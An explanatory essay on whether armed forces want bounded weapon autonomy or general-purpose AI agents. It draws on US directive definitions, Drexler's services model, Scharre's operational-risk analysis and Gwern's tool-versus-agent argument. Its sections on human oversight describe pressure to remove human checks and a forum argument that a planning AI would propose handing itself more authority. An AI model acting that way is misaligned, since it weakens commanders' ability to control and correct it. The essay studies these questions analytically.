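# Whether militaries want narrow weapon autonomy or general-purpose AI agents

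## Weapon autonomy, general-purpose agents and bounded services

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in weapons, such as drones that follow a target or munitions that home in on a radar, and in headquarters, where officers read intelligence, plan operations, arrange supplies and write orders. For weapons, defence ministries usually say they want machines that behave predictably within limits a person has set. Headquarters work touches on almost every subject, so software that helps with all of it needs similarly broad knowledge. It is an open question whether armed forces will settle for machines limited to set tasks or will come to insist on AI agents that can take on nearly any task. The answer affects whether states could ever agree to limit such agents.

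A headquarters exists to help its commander decide, and the commander holds the authority to order the use of force. The staff is divided into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, and acts only in the commander's name. In a typical planning cycle, the intelligence section describes the enemy and the ground, and planners draft several candidate plans, called courses of action. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders for the units below, which hold most of the weapons. Many Western armies follow a doctrine of mission command, under which the order sets an aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The kill chain, meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, spans both the headquarters and the units. An analyst in the headquarters may find the target, and a crew or a machine far away may strike it.

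Staff work requires wide knowledge but gives an AI agent little power to act on its own, while a weapon needs very little knowledge but does something nobody can undo.

### How US policy sorts weapons

The definitions that turn up most often in public debate are American. They come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials know as Directive 3000.09. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

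This policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying the individual target, or the particular group of targets, to attack. The Israeli Harpy is an old example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into, and from the early 1990s it could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

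Within that class, the Pentagon distinguishes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operator can watch an engagement and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, saying they can fly a whole mission by themselves while an operator watches.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is one example. In earlier versions, an operator did most of the flying and chose the target, then guidance software took over for the final dive and pursued that target even if the data link failed. A homing missile that locks on after launch also qualifies if crews use it in a way that makes it very likely that its seeker will find only the chosen target.

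The term "specific target group" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In a case raised by Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, since nobody selected the individual vehicles and the group no longer exists.

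The categories also depend as much on how a weapon is used as on how it is engineered. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described operators of the Altius drone making the final call to engage or abort. If that account is right, they used the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it could work as an autonomous weapon and Anduril sold it as an operator-supervised one.

The Pentagon requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that has no fixed definition and varies with context. Many autonomous weapons must also go through a senior review. Weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. This is bounded autonomy, in which a machine can act without a person only within a set task, place and time. The policy does not cover cyber capabilities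 or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes planning software that suggests what to bomb, even if that software heavily influences the strike.

### What a general-purpose agent does

A language model is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by writing an ordinary program that calls it in a loop.

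Suppose an officer asks for a way to get fuel to a brigade on the far side of a river by Thursday. The program passes the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools, which might include searching a database of stocks, calculating a route and drafting a message. The model works on the problem in writing and then requests a tool, for instance a query about the load limits of the bridges. The program runs the query and adds the result to the model's text, which the model uses to write the next step. If the nearest bridge cannot bear a tanker, the model may drop that route, work out a ferry schedule, and pass the schedule to a second copy of the model to check for mistakes. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete, when the budget of time or money runs out, or when a person stops it.

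The same loop can handle tasks unrelated to fuel. Given other instructions and tools, the model can sort intelligence reports or write software. A general-purpose agent is an AI system that can take on many kinds of task and use tools to carry out many-step work towards a goal by itself. Its effect on the world depends heavily on which tools it has. If it can only draft messages, an officer still has to send the one that moves the convoy, but if it can also send messages, it can move the convoy without the officer.

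Scale AI combines these under the term "agentic warfare". Just Security reports that the company describes systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. Commanders may not make the final decision when such systems execute actions rather than propose them. It is unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

### Competence and authority

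Debate about military AI often merges two properties that can vary separately. Breadth of competence is the range of tasks a system can do well. Breadth of authority is the range of actions it may take without a person's approval, over what area, and for how long. Four systems show the difference: a radar-hunting loitering munition, a chatbot that summarises reports, a planning tool that proposes options, and an agent with a standing objective and the power to act on it.

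| | Narrow authority | Broad authority |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow competence | Radar-hunting loitering munition | None of the four (a land mine comes close) |
| Broad competence | Chatbot that summarises reports; planning tool that proposes options | Agent with a standing objective and power to act |

The munition's permission is narrow, even though it can kill without a person approving the strike. It covers one kind of act against one kind of emitter, in one area, until the fuel runs out. The grid measures how wide a permission is but not how grave the permitted act is, which is a real limitation. A land mine has almost no competence, yet it can stay armed for decades against whoever steps on it.

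The chatbot needs broad competence because the reports might concern a port strike one day and a missile test the next, but it only returns text. The planning tool is harder to classify. It has no formal authority, and a commander with an hour and a good staff can reject every option it offers. But a commander with two minutes may take the first option on the list, in which case the tool has in effect made the choice, even though nobody changed its permissions.

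Changing the permissions is also easy. Somebody can turn the planning tool into an agent with power to act by adding a few tools to its list, replacing the single request with a standing objective ("keep the brigade supplied") and removing the approval required at each step. Evidence that armed forces want broadly competent systems therefore doesn't by itself show that they want to give those systems broad authority, but a force that has bought such a system already has most of what it would need to do so.

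### Drexler's services

Much early writing about advanced AI, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), pictured a single powerful agent pursuing its own goal. Bostrom argued that, for a wide range of goals, such an agent would have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and make itself more intelligent, so even a harmless-sounding aim could end in catastrophe. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts instead from the tasks people want AI systems to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, each of which has an end.

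An AI service here means a system that performs a defined task on request, delivers the result and stops, however capable it is. Drexler writes that such services aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A system that spent effort on its own survival or on hoarding resources would do the task more slowly and less efficiently, so developers who optimise for the task will tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler holds that this remains true at any level of intelligence. Generality comes from the whole collection of services, which can also build new ones on request. People and AI tools make improvements by developing new systems, so no single system has to rewrite itself. Agents also exist in this model, as products for particular jobs.

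The proposal relies on separating competence from authority, since a system's actions can be limited without limiting its knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system that could translate any text well would need some grasp of chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but its task would still be only to turn one string of words into another.

Drexler says little about armed forces. He writes that military competition is a powerful drive but does not in itself call for agents with open-ended aims, because buyers care about the quality of a service and how hard it is to get. He expects armed forces to hand fast tactical actions to machines and keep strategic choices for people. He concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build such agents "unless actively prevented", partly because good services make them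 easier to build. His remedy is more services, in the form of AI-designed defences that are tested against simulated attacks, in place before any dangerous agent appears, and backed by far more resources than an attacker could muster. He leaves open how the interests of powerful states might come to favour such a scheme.

Drexler expected broad ability to come from joining many specialised components, and he thought that building it into a single system would be harder and bring no clear benefit. Language models have since combined many abilities in one system, and turning one into an agent takes little more than a loop and a list of tools. The claim that general agents are harder to build is therefore much weaker now. What armed forces choose is a fair test of the separate claim that buyers gain little by giving a system open-ended goals.

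### Why military demand matters to an agreement

If bounded services meet everyone's needs, states give up little by joining an agreement against uncontrolled general agents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement along these lines, in which a coalition of states would restrict research that leads to more capable general models but still allow safe narrow ones. Its measures against proliferation, starting with export controls on AI chips, would mainly affect states outside the agreement.

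A defence ministry that is content with homing munitions and target-recognition software would lose nothing it cares about under an agreement that bans creating stronger AI models. A ministry whose headquarters runs on general-purpose agents, and which expects better ones next year, has a reason to keep its government out of the agreement or to cheat. Chip controls might contain a small holdout state, meaning one that refuses to join or keeps what the agreement forbids. If the holdout is the United States or China, the other members have a strong reason to leave. Much would depend on whether armed forces found existing agents good enough, since the ban would presumably leave those agents in service.

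Critics of AI agreements make this objection more generally, arguing that the advantage from defecting first is too large for any agreement to last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a partial answer: verification can make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which makes defecting less valuable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between two rivals and finds that cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can hold through month 18.9. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of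 monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

The number of months depends on the example's assumptions, and the condition is more useful. Military demand would affect the condition by changing how much a state gains from a pause. A state whose armed forces rely on general agents gains less, so it would abandon the agreement earlier and at a lower cost of monitoring.

### How to tell what armed forces want

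Evidence of what an armed force wants comes from people in different roles. Its lawyers and policy officials write rules, its procurement officers make purchases, its units run trials, its officers answer surveys and give speeches, and its soldiers use what they have. Each of these kinds of evidence can mislead.

Written policy is often slow to change. The Pentagon's definitions date from January 2023, before language models could do much useful work as agents, so the omission of such agents is weak evidence about demand. Policy is also not always consistent. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Just Security describes a White House memorandum, apparently the same order, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update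 its directive on weapon autonomy.

Spending is better evidence of what militaries want than statements are, because it costs more, but a force can only buy what suppliers sell. It may also buy AI for both weapons and office work. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported on a new American command meant to fix an acquisition system that lags behind the technology. A week later, Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on the use of AI for classification, which is administrative work.

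A trial shows how a system performed for the officers who took part, but not that the force wants it, since a force may run a trial to find out whether it does. Surveys record opinions about machines that many respondents have never used. Use in war is stronger evidence of what militaries want, but it can also reflect necessity. When jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, a force may accept autonomy that it would have refused in peacetime. Much of the other evidence is secret.

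Just Security notes that contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the contract. A count of "agentic" software purchases could therefore reflect marketing trends as much as any military desire to let software act on its own.

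## The theoretical cases for bounded systems and for general agents

Armed forces have good reasons to want narrow machines as well as broad ones, and theorists had set out most of these reasons before anyone could build a useful language model. The case for narrow machines grew out of thinking about how much harm a weapon does after it goes wrong and before somebody stops it.

### Operational risk

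The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts a machine as failing whenever it stops behaving as its operator intended, whether because of a bug, a hacker or unusual weather. The risk of using the machine, expressed as an expected loss, is the chance of such a failure multiplied by the damage the machine can do before people regain control. That damage depends on how dangerous the task is, how long people take to notice and intervene, how fast the machine works, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

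Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew that launches it knows or suspects is there. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Scharre then imagines two versions of a reusable drone with several missiles, only one of which needs a person to approve each target.

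Suppose the sensor starts mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit only a friendly radar in its narrow field of view, and the crew can decline to fire the next missile. A Harpy has hours to find a wrong target, and its operators may have no way to call it back, but it can destroy only one. The drone that needs permission to fire might waste a missile before its controller notices the error, while the one that doesn't could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

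The sensor is equally bad in all four cases, so the differences in risk come from how much each weapon may do before a person makes another decision. Scharre points out that, in general, a machine's complexity is independent of the kind of control people keep over it. His argument against autonomous weapons is therefore mainly against giving machines broad authority, and it would apply to a very simple machine too.

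Having a person watch a system doesn't always shorten the time to recovery. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators tried hard but could not work out what the plant was doing. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

Copies of a machine can also fail together. Scharre observes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every weapon of that type. In a hypothetical force of 10,000 crews, each with a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day, there would be about 100 errors a day, scattered along the front. If the force instead had 10,000 identical weapons and a 1% daily chance that a shared flaw would show itself, all 10,000 would fail together on about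 one day in 100. The average is the same, but an army can survive 100 scattered errors a day and might not survive 10,000 at once. Headquarters that all run on copies of one model face the same problem, although there is usually more time to correct a bad plan than a faulty missile.

### Behaviour nobody can test in advance

Scharre argues that broader competence makes a system harder to test. A simple machine in a simple setting is easy to predict. A more capable machine is less brittle because it can handle more situations, but its operators find it harder to know its limits. Complex systems may behave well nearly all the time, so Scharre doesn't call them unpredictable, but he argues that nobody can confirm in advance the conditions under which they will behave badly.

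Ordinary software already has this problem. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost the use of all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not caught the failure, even though the date line was a known feature of the route.

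Neural networks are worse in this respect because they have no written rules for an engineer to read. Testers can only sample their behaviour, and detecting rare failures takes very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. A general-purpose agent might get any request, so it is hard even to define a representative set of trials.

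War makes this harder because the enemy helps choose the conditions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) revives an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas objected that the programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and that the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of the attack. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would allow no repairs, so the software would have to work the first time it was used in combat.

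Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, but Lindsay thinks his objection survives because the difficulty lies in war and in military organisations as much as in the code. It seems much weaker for staff work than for weapons. A headquarters can use planning software in weekly exercises, find its faults and fix them, a process that a missile shield would have lacked. But exercises cannot reproduce an enemy who has studied the software and wants it to fail.

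### Data and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022) argue that armed forces which rely more on AI will depend more on people. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, whether about the future or the identity of a blurry vehicle, and judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

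How far a machine can take over a task depends on whether the data are good and whether anyone can specify the required judgment beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), an earlier version of the argument, presents these two conditions in a grid, with an example for each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
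| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Weapons are most worrying when they have clear instructions but poor data. A machine ordered to destroy tanks will carry out its orders even if it has too little information to tell a tank from a tractor. By contrast, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation in supply and paperwork, because peacetime bureaucracy has already put that work into a form a machine can handle. On this view, a force could sensibly give a machine more freedom in a supply depot than at the front.

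Tasks can move within the grid. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to respond to good machine prediction by changing the problem, so that old data no longer apply. AI has also changed since 2020. They had in mind systems that learn one task from many examples, whereas a language model has broad knowledge from its training and can often handle an unfamiliar supply problem with few records. That probably moves a good deal of staff work towards the "plentiful" column, though broad knowledge doesn't reveal the current location of the enemy's reserves.

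The distinction between easy and difficult judgment has held up better. A capable model can write plausible rules of engagement and estimate the casualties from crossing a river at each of two places. But better prediction doesn't determine how many casualties somebody is prepared to accept to make the crossing.

### Mission command and the missing subordinate

People also remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre said that such a weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle". But the people responsible may know less about what they are authorising. A crew that fires a HARM can consider whether that particular radar stands beside a school, while a crew that launches a Harpy can consider only whether attacking radars in that general area is acceptable.

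Advocates of agents have a good reply to much of this, because armies already delegate to people whose reasoning they can't inspect. Under mission command, a captain gets an aim and works out how to reach it. Nobody has tested the captain in 30,000 trials, and the captain will meet situations that nobody foresaw when giving the orders. If commanders accept that, they need a reason to refuse a machine that makes better choices.

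The obvious reason is accountability. *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), an article by the retired colonel John Herrman, proposes embedding agents in staffs as "accountable" members of the team. The article identifies Herrman as a co-founder of Exia Labs, which sells such agents. It is hard to see what "accountable" could mean here. A captain who abuses discretion can lose their command, their career or, after a court martial, their liberty. That prospect influences how captains act, and the people they wrong have somebody to hold to account. An agent's developers can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent further mistakes but does not make the agent answerable for those it has already made.

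This doesn't rule out delegation. A commander already remains responsible for delegated tasks, and could accept responsibility for an agent's work as for a captain's. But the commander would then carry all of the blame instead of sharing it, and would want either more proof that the agent works or less scope for it to go wrong. Discretion also involves more than skill at achieving the aim. In the same lecture, Scharre described a situation from his own service in which he believed a robot that followed the rules of war would have fired at a little girl. He asked how anyone could write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right. Developers can train an agent to hold back or ask, but a commander has less evidence about when it will do so than about when a captain they have known for ten years will.

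Mission command also benefits from differences among captains. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* asks whether an army whose commanders consult AI at every level would centralise command after all, "not at the top, but within an imperfect model". If a hundred captains all take the same model's advice, they act in some ways like a single captain. Using several models would help, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

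The analogy with subordinates therefore seems to work for tasks whose results a commander can review before they take effect, such as a supply schedule or a draft order. It works much less well when the agent has discretion over irreversible actions.

### Why a headquarters might want general agents

Staff problems rarely fall within one specialty. Herrman recalls planning in January 2022 for the evacuation of civilians from Ukraine, when the XVIII Airborne Corps needed an airfield in Poland that could take both evacuees and large transport aircraft. The planners expected American headquarters in Europe to have the details on file, but it didn't. They circled candidates on a paper map, spent most of a day searching scattered sources for runway lengths and fuel capacity, and then sent people to inspect the sites, which took weeks. The question involved engineering, fuel, geography and an ally's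 infrastructure, and nobody could have commissioned a tool for it in advance because it was unforeseen.

Two American officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, make the same case more generally in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*. They want the Pentagon to experiment with agents that could rank targets as conditions change, spot shortages of fuel or munitions before they occur, argue the enemy's side during planning, and write the resulting orders. They expect that writing orders this way would alone save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle.

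A force that buys a separate tool for each job has to make the tools work together. Ten tools that all exchange information form 45 pairs, and the two systems in any pair can define the same number differently. Herrman gives an example, though he uses it to make a different point. In 2017, rockets from an American battalion fighting Islamic State were landing five to ten metres off target. The fire-control software measured elevation from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, while the launcher measured it from sea level. Nobody had complained, and the error was found only because a commander insisted on assessing every strike.

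A general agent can read both manuals and might notice the mismatch, but it still needs access to both systems. Herrman admits that old platforms, classification barriers and competing standards will hinder it. The agent mostly replaces the officer who copies answers from one screen to another.

The other argument is about speed. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which partly advertises the company's planning products, compares an armed force that uses agents to a chess player who makes three moves for every one of the opponent's. It argues that commanders should supervise rather than approve each action, while agents make the first attempt at interpreting events and proposing responses. Where jamming cuts communications, systems may have to run fully autonomously for long periods.

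Scale AI's own design is closer to narrow tools than this suggests. It uses groups of specialised agents. One reads satellite images, another reads intercepted signals and another runs simulations, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". Drexler could have described much of this as a collection of services, apart from the passages on jamming.

### From tools to agents

The best-known argument that such arrangements won't last is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave people to act, because agents are better at both acting and thinking.

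The claim about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *f* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*f* times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the decision. As the program gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the program's owner gains more by removing the overseer.

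People may also stop adding anything to what the machine can do alone. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which humans play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the machine proposed moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

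One argument for general agents is that intelligence itself involves action. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to work on a question and which outside software to use will learn more and answer better than one that passively turns input into output. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool.

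Language models have largely confirmed this second claim, since they work better when they can search, run code and check their own results. But the claim doesn't fully support Gwern's argument, because much of an agent's ability comes from being free to look things up and try things out, and a headquarters could allow all of that while letting only its officers send orders. The short proof has a similar gap, because it considers only the best an agent could do, and a commander also has to consider the worst.

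Gwern applies the argument from speed directly to war, citing signs that heavy workloads were leading the people who oversee American drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny, and predicts a slide towards full autonomy. Gwern also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures, such as the hacking of a whole drone fleet, "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents. Scharre gives the same reasons for caution, and they apply more strongly to armed forces than to a trading firm, which risks its own money when it removes its human overseers.

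### Planning as a service

Drexler answers that planning, at any level of ability, can be a service. The task ends when the plan is delivered, and someone else can decide whether to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, whose defence of tool AI Gwern quotes at length, argued that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some goal, but the tool then displays the result while the agent executes it. His example was Google Maps, which can find a better route than its user could without needing to drive the car.

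A general staff already works in much this way. It may be cleverer and better informed than its commander, but it has no authority of its own. Staff officers have provided planning as a service for two centuries, and commanders don't seem to have wanted a staff that could take military action on its own.

The separation can weaken, though. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that a planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources will count itself among them, and so predicts that good plans will include handing more of the work to the AI. This is less alarming in a headquarters, where an officer could see the proposal in the plan and strike it out, but an officer may not want to do so after seeing the last 50 such proposals work well.

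A plan can also be too good for people to check. An article in War on the Rocks assumes that AI should shape command decisions at the higher levels of war, but warns that commanders may end up carrying out strategies they can't understand. Gwern relays a related warning that a tool's summary may omit the drawback its user would have cared about most.

Planning and execution are clearly separate when the plan is a document finished before the operation starts. When drones, jammers and supply runs need a new plan every 30 seconds, the person who approves each plan does little more than determine how fast the operation moves. Drexler's claim seems right for most of a headquarters' work and wrong for its fastest work, which may be why he expected armed forces to give that work to machines.

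### The claim that AI cannot command

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that worry about brilliant machine planners is misplaced because command depends on abduction, which means inferring an explanation that would make sense of a puzzling fact. For example, if enemy bridging units are moving away from the river, a commander has to judge whether they are retreating, bluffing, or heading for a crossing 40 kilometres upstream. Machine learning, in their view, performs only induction, which generalises from past cases, and the two kinds of reasoning are so different that more data and computing power will never close the gap.

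*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* includes an apocryphal story that makes fun of machine induction. The Americans load a computer with data on the Vietnam War and ask it when they will win. When they come back after the weekend, the computer has answered that they won in 1965.

As a claim about what machines can infer, this now looks wrong. In 2026 language models routinely trace a fault in unfamiliar software from its symptoms to a cause that nobody had described to them, which is a clear case of abduction. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades, which takes a good deal of guessing at what might be true. Hunter and Bowen add in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. Models that write software, read maps and draft orders may not fully qualify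 as general AI, but the claim that no known research programme could lead to it is no longer tenable.

Hunter and Bowen also appeal to undecidability, the mathematical result that for certain kinds of questions, no procedure can answer every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to be undecidable, and war is surely messier than a card game. But human generals can't solve undecidable problems either. They look for a move that is good enough, and a machine can do the same.

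A weaker version of the argument still has force. Software and mathematics give quick, reliable feedback because a program runs or it doesn't, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. The commander at the river may not learn what the bridging units were doing until they start building a bridge, and the enemy is trying to make the wrong explanation look right. Models have had far less practice at this kind of judgment than at programming, so their success at programming is limited evidence of how well they would do here. Human commanders also get poor feedback, so this is a reason for caution about everyone's plans, not proof that a machine can't produce good ones.

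### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates how much human checks can matter. The US Army's planning process has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames them against the enemy's likely responses, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and produces the orders. Suppose an agent does the work of every step and gets each one right 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that any uncorrected error spoils the plan. If no human corrected its errors, about 30% of its plans would be spoiled.

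Without checks, the chance of a sound plan is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. If officers review each step and correct four errors in five, the chance of an uncorrected error per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a sound plan rises to about 93%. If each review takes 20 minutes, the seven reviews add 140 minutes.

A supporter of bounded systems would say that no army should act on plans when three in ten are faulty, and that 140 minutes of checking is a short delay. Planning by hand takes hours or days, and Scale AI complains of cycles that last months, so a force that checked every plan would still work far faster than it does today.

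Someone who favours agents will point to the time the officers' checks take. If the agent needs ten minutes for the whole process and the checks take another 140, a faster agent barely shortens the total. A rival who skips the checks can produce 15 plans in the same 150 minutes. About ten of them will be sound, and the latest will reflect what happened in the last quarter of an hour.

Both conclusions are sensitive to how good the machine is, and to whether officers ever do harm by "correcting" a step that was right.

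| Chance of a sound plan | Agent right 95% of the time per step | Agent right 99% of the time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 70% | 93% |
| Officers catch four errors in five | 93% | 99% |
| Same, but officers also spoil one good step in 100 | 87% | 92% |

An agent that goes from getting 95% of steps right to 99% gains as much as the checks provided, and takes no extra time. Checking the better agent still helps if the officers never spoil a good step. If they spoil even one good step in 100, the checks do slightly more harm than good. Gwern thinks this happened in chess.

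The assumption that officers catch four errors in five is also generous. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes much of the danger to how people work with AI, including their tendency to trust it too readily. If officers caught only half of the 95% agent's errors, the chance of a sound plan would be 84%, with the time unchanged at 140 minutes.

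A force might do better to check less often and more carefully. One final review that caught four in five faulty plans would raise the 95% agent's share of sound plans to 94%. It would take 20 minutes, plus the time to redo the bad plans. But a mistake in the mission analysis is hard to see in a polished order six steps later, and if the review caught only half of the faulty plans, the share would be 85%. A likely compromise is to check the mission analysis closely, because an error there affects every later step, and to check again when the commander approves a course of action, which the process requires anyway.

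How much review time matters depends on the task. Spending 140 minutes on reviews on Tuesday makes almost no difference to a river crossing planned for Thursday. But a missile that arrives in four minutes leaves no time for even one review, so a force has to decide beforehand what the machine may do.

### Limits on authority and limits on competence

Headquarters would want general agents mostly for their broad competence. Handling the Polish airfield, the mismatched elevations and the hundreds of hours of order-writing takes a system that knows a great deal and can look up the rest, but the system doesn't need the power to commit forces. Staffs would get nearly everything Farnell and Coffey ask for under a rule that let agents search, calculate and draft as they like but required a person to approve anything that moves troops or uses force.

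Limiting persistence as well would probably make agents only slightly less useful. Each agent would get a task with a defined end and stop when it reached it, so no agent would pursue an objective of its own from one month to the next. A supply agent could start each morning from the previous day's records, but its objective would lapse unless an officer renewed its instructions.

Such limits would be a handicap where links fail or time is very short, as with drones under jamming, missile defence, and perhaps network defence. Bounded autonomy is enough for much of that work, without a general-purpose agent. The hard case is a force that expects to lose contact with its headquarters for days and wants a system that can replan the whole operation in the meantime, because limiting the system's authority would prevent it from doing so.

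Strong military demand for capable AI implies resistance to the limits on competence that the proposed agreement against superintelligence relies on, but it doesn't by itself imply resistance to every limit on agents. A defence ministry could accept that its planning agent must ask before it acts and still refuse to give up a more capable agent the following year.

It would be hard to verify that an agent on a classified network must wait for an officer's approval. Inspectors can look for large stocks of chips and for the training of new models, because both are big and use a lot of power. But the approval requirement is a software setting that a force could change in an afternoon, and it would most likely do so when it began to lose a war.

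## What directives, doctrine and law require

The US military has a written rule about how much a weapon may do before a person makes another decision. The Department of Defense first issued this rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, announced the new version on an official site and described its core as unchanged. The directive binds the armed services, but it isn't a law, and the department can rewrite it. The few differences between the two versions show what officials wanted to change after ten years.

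### Human judgment and testing

The central clause requires weapons that let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The inclusion of commanders matters because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to send a weapon into a certain area at a certain hour, and no operator need do anything afterwards. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the clause this way. According to Just Security, American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the clause was deliberately vague. Officials who don't know what weapons they will want in ten years have good reason to write a vague standard, so the clause is weak evidence of how much autonomy they want.

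The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This partly answers Parnas's objection that an enemy would make the programmers' assumptions wrong, although testers can only try countermeasures that somebody has thought of. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" such performance, whereas the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" in it. The newer wording suits neural networks better, because testers can only sample a network's behaviour.

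Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once it is in service, engineers must test later changes to make sure that no safety feature has got worse. This retesting is manageable for a missile whose software changes once a year. A weapon built around a commercial language model, which its developer might replace every few months, would need retesting almost continuously. Programme managers therefore have a practical reason to prefer narrow software in weapons.

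### Limits on time and area

In 2012 a US Department of Defense directive required autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within the time their commander intended. The 2023 version added a limit on area, along with other "environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that can't keep to these limits must stop the engagement or seek an operator's input before continuing.

The directive sets no maximum duration or area. A commander might intend three minutes over one runway or three hours over a province, and a weapon that kept to either instruction would comply. In Scharre's terms, the rule limits the damage a faulty weapon can do before a person decides again, but the commander sets that limit.

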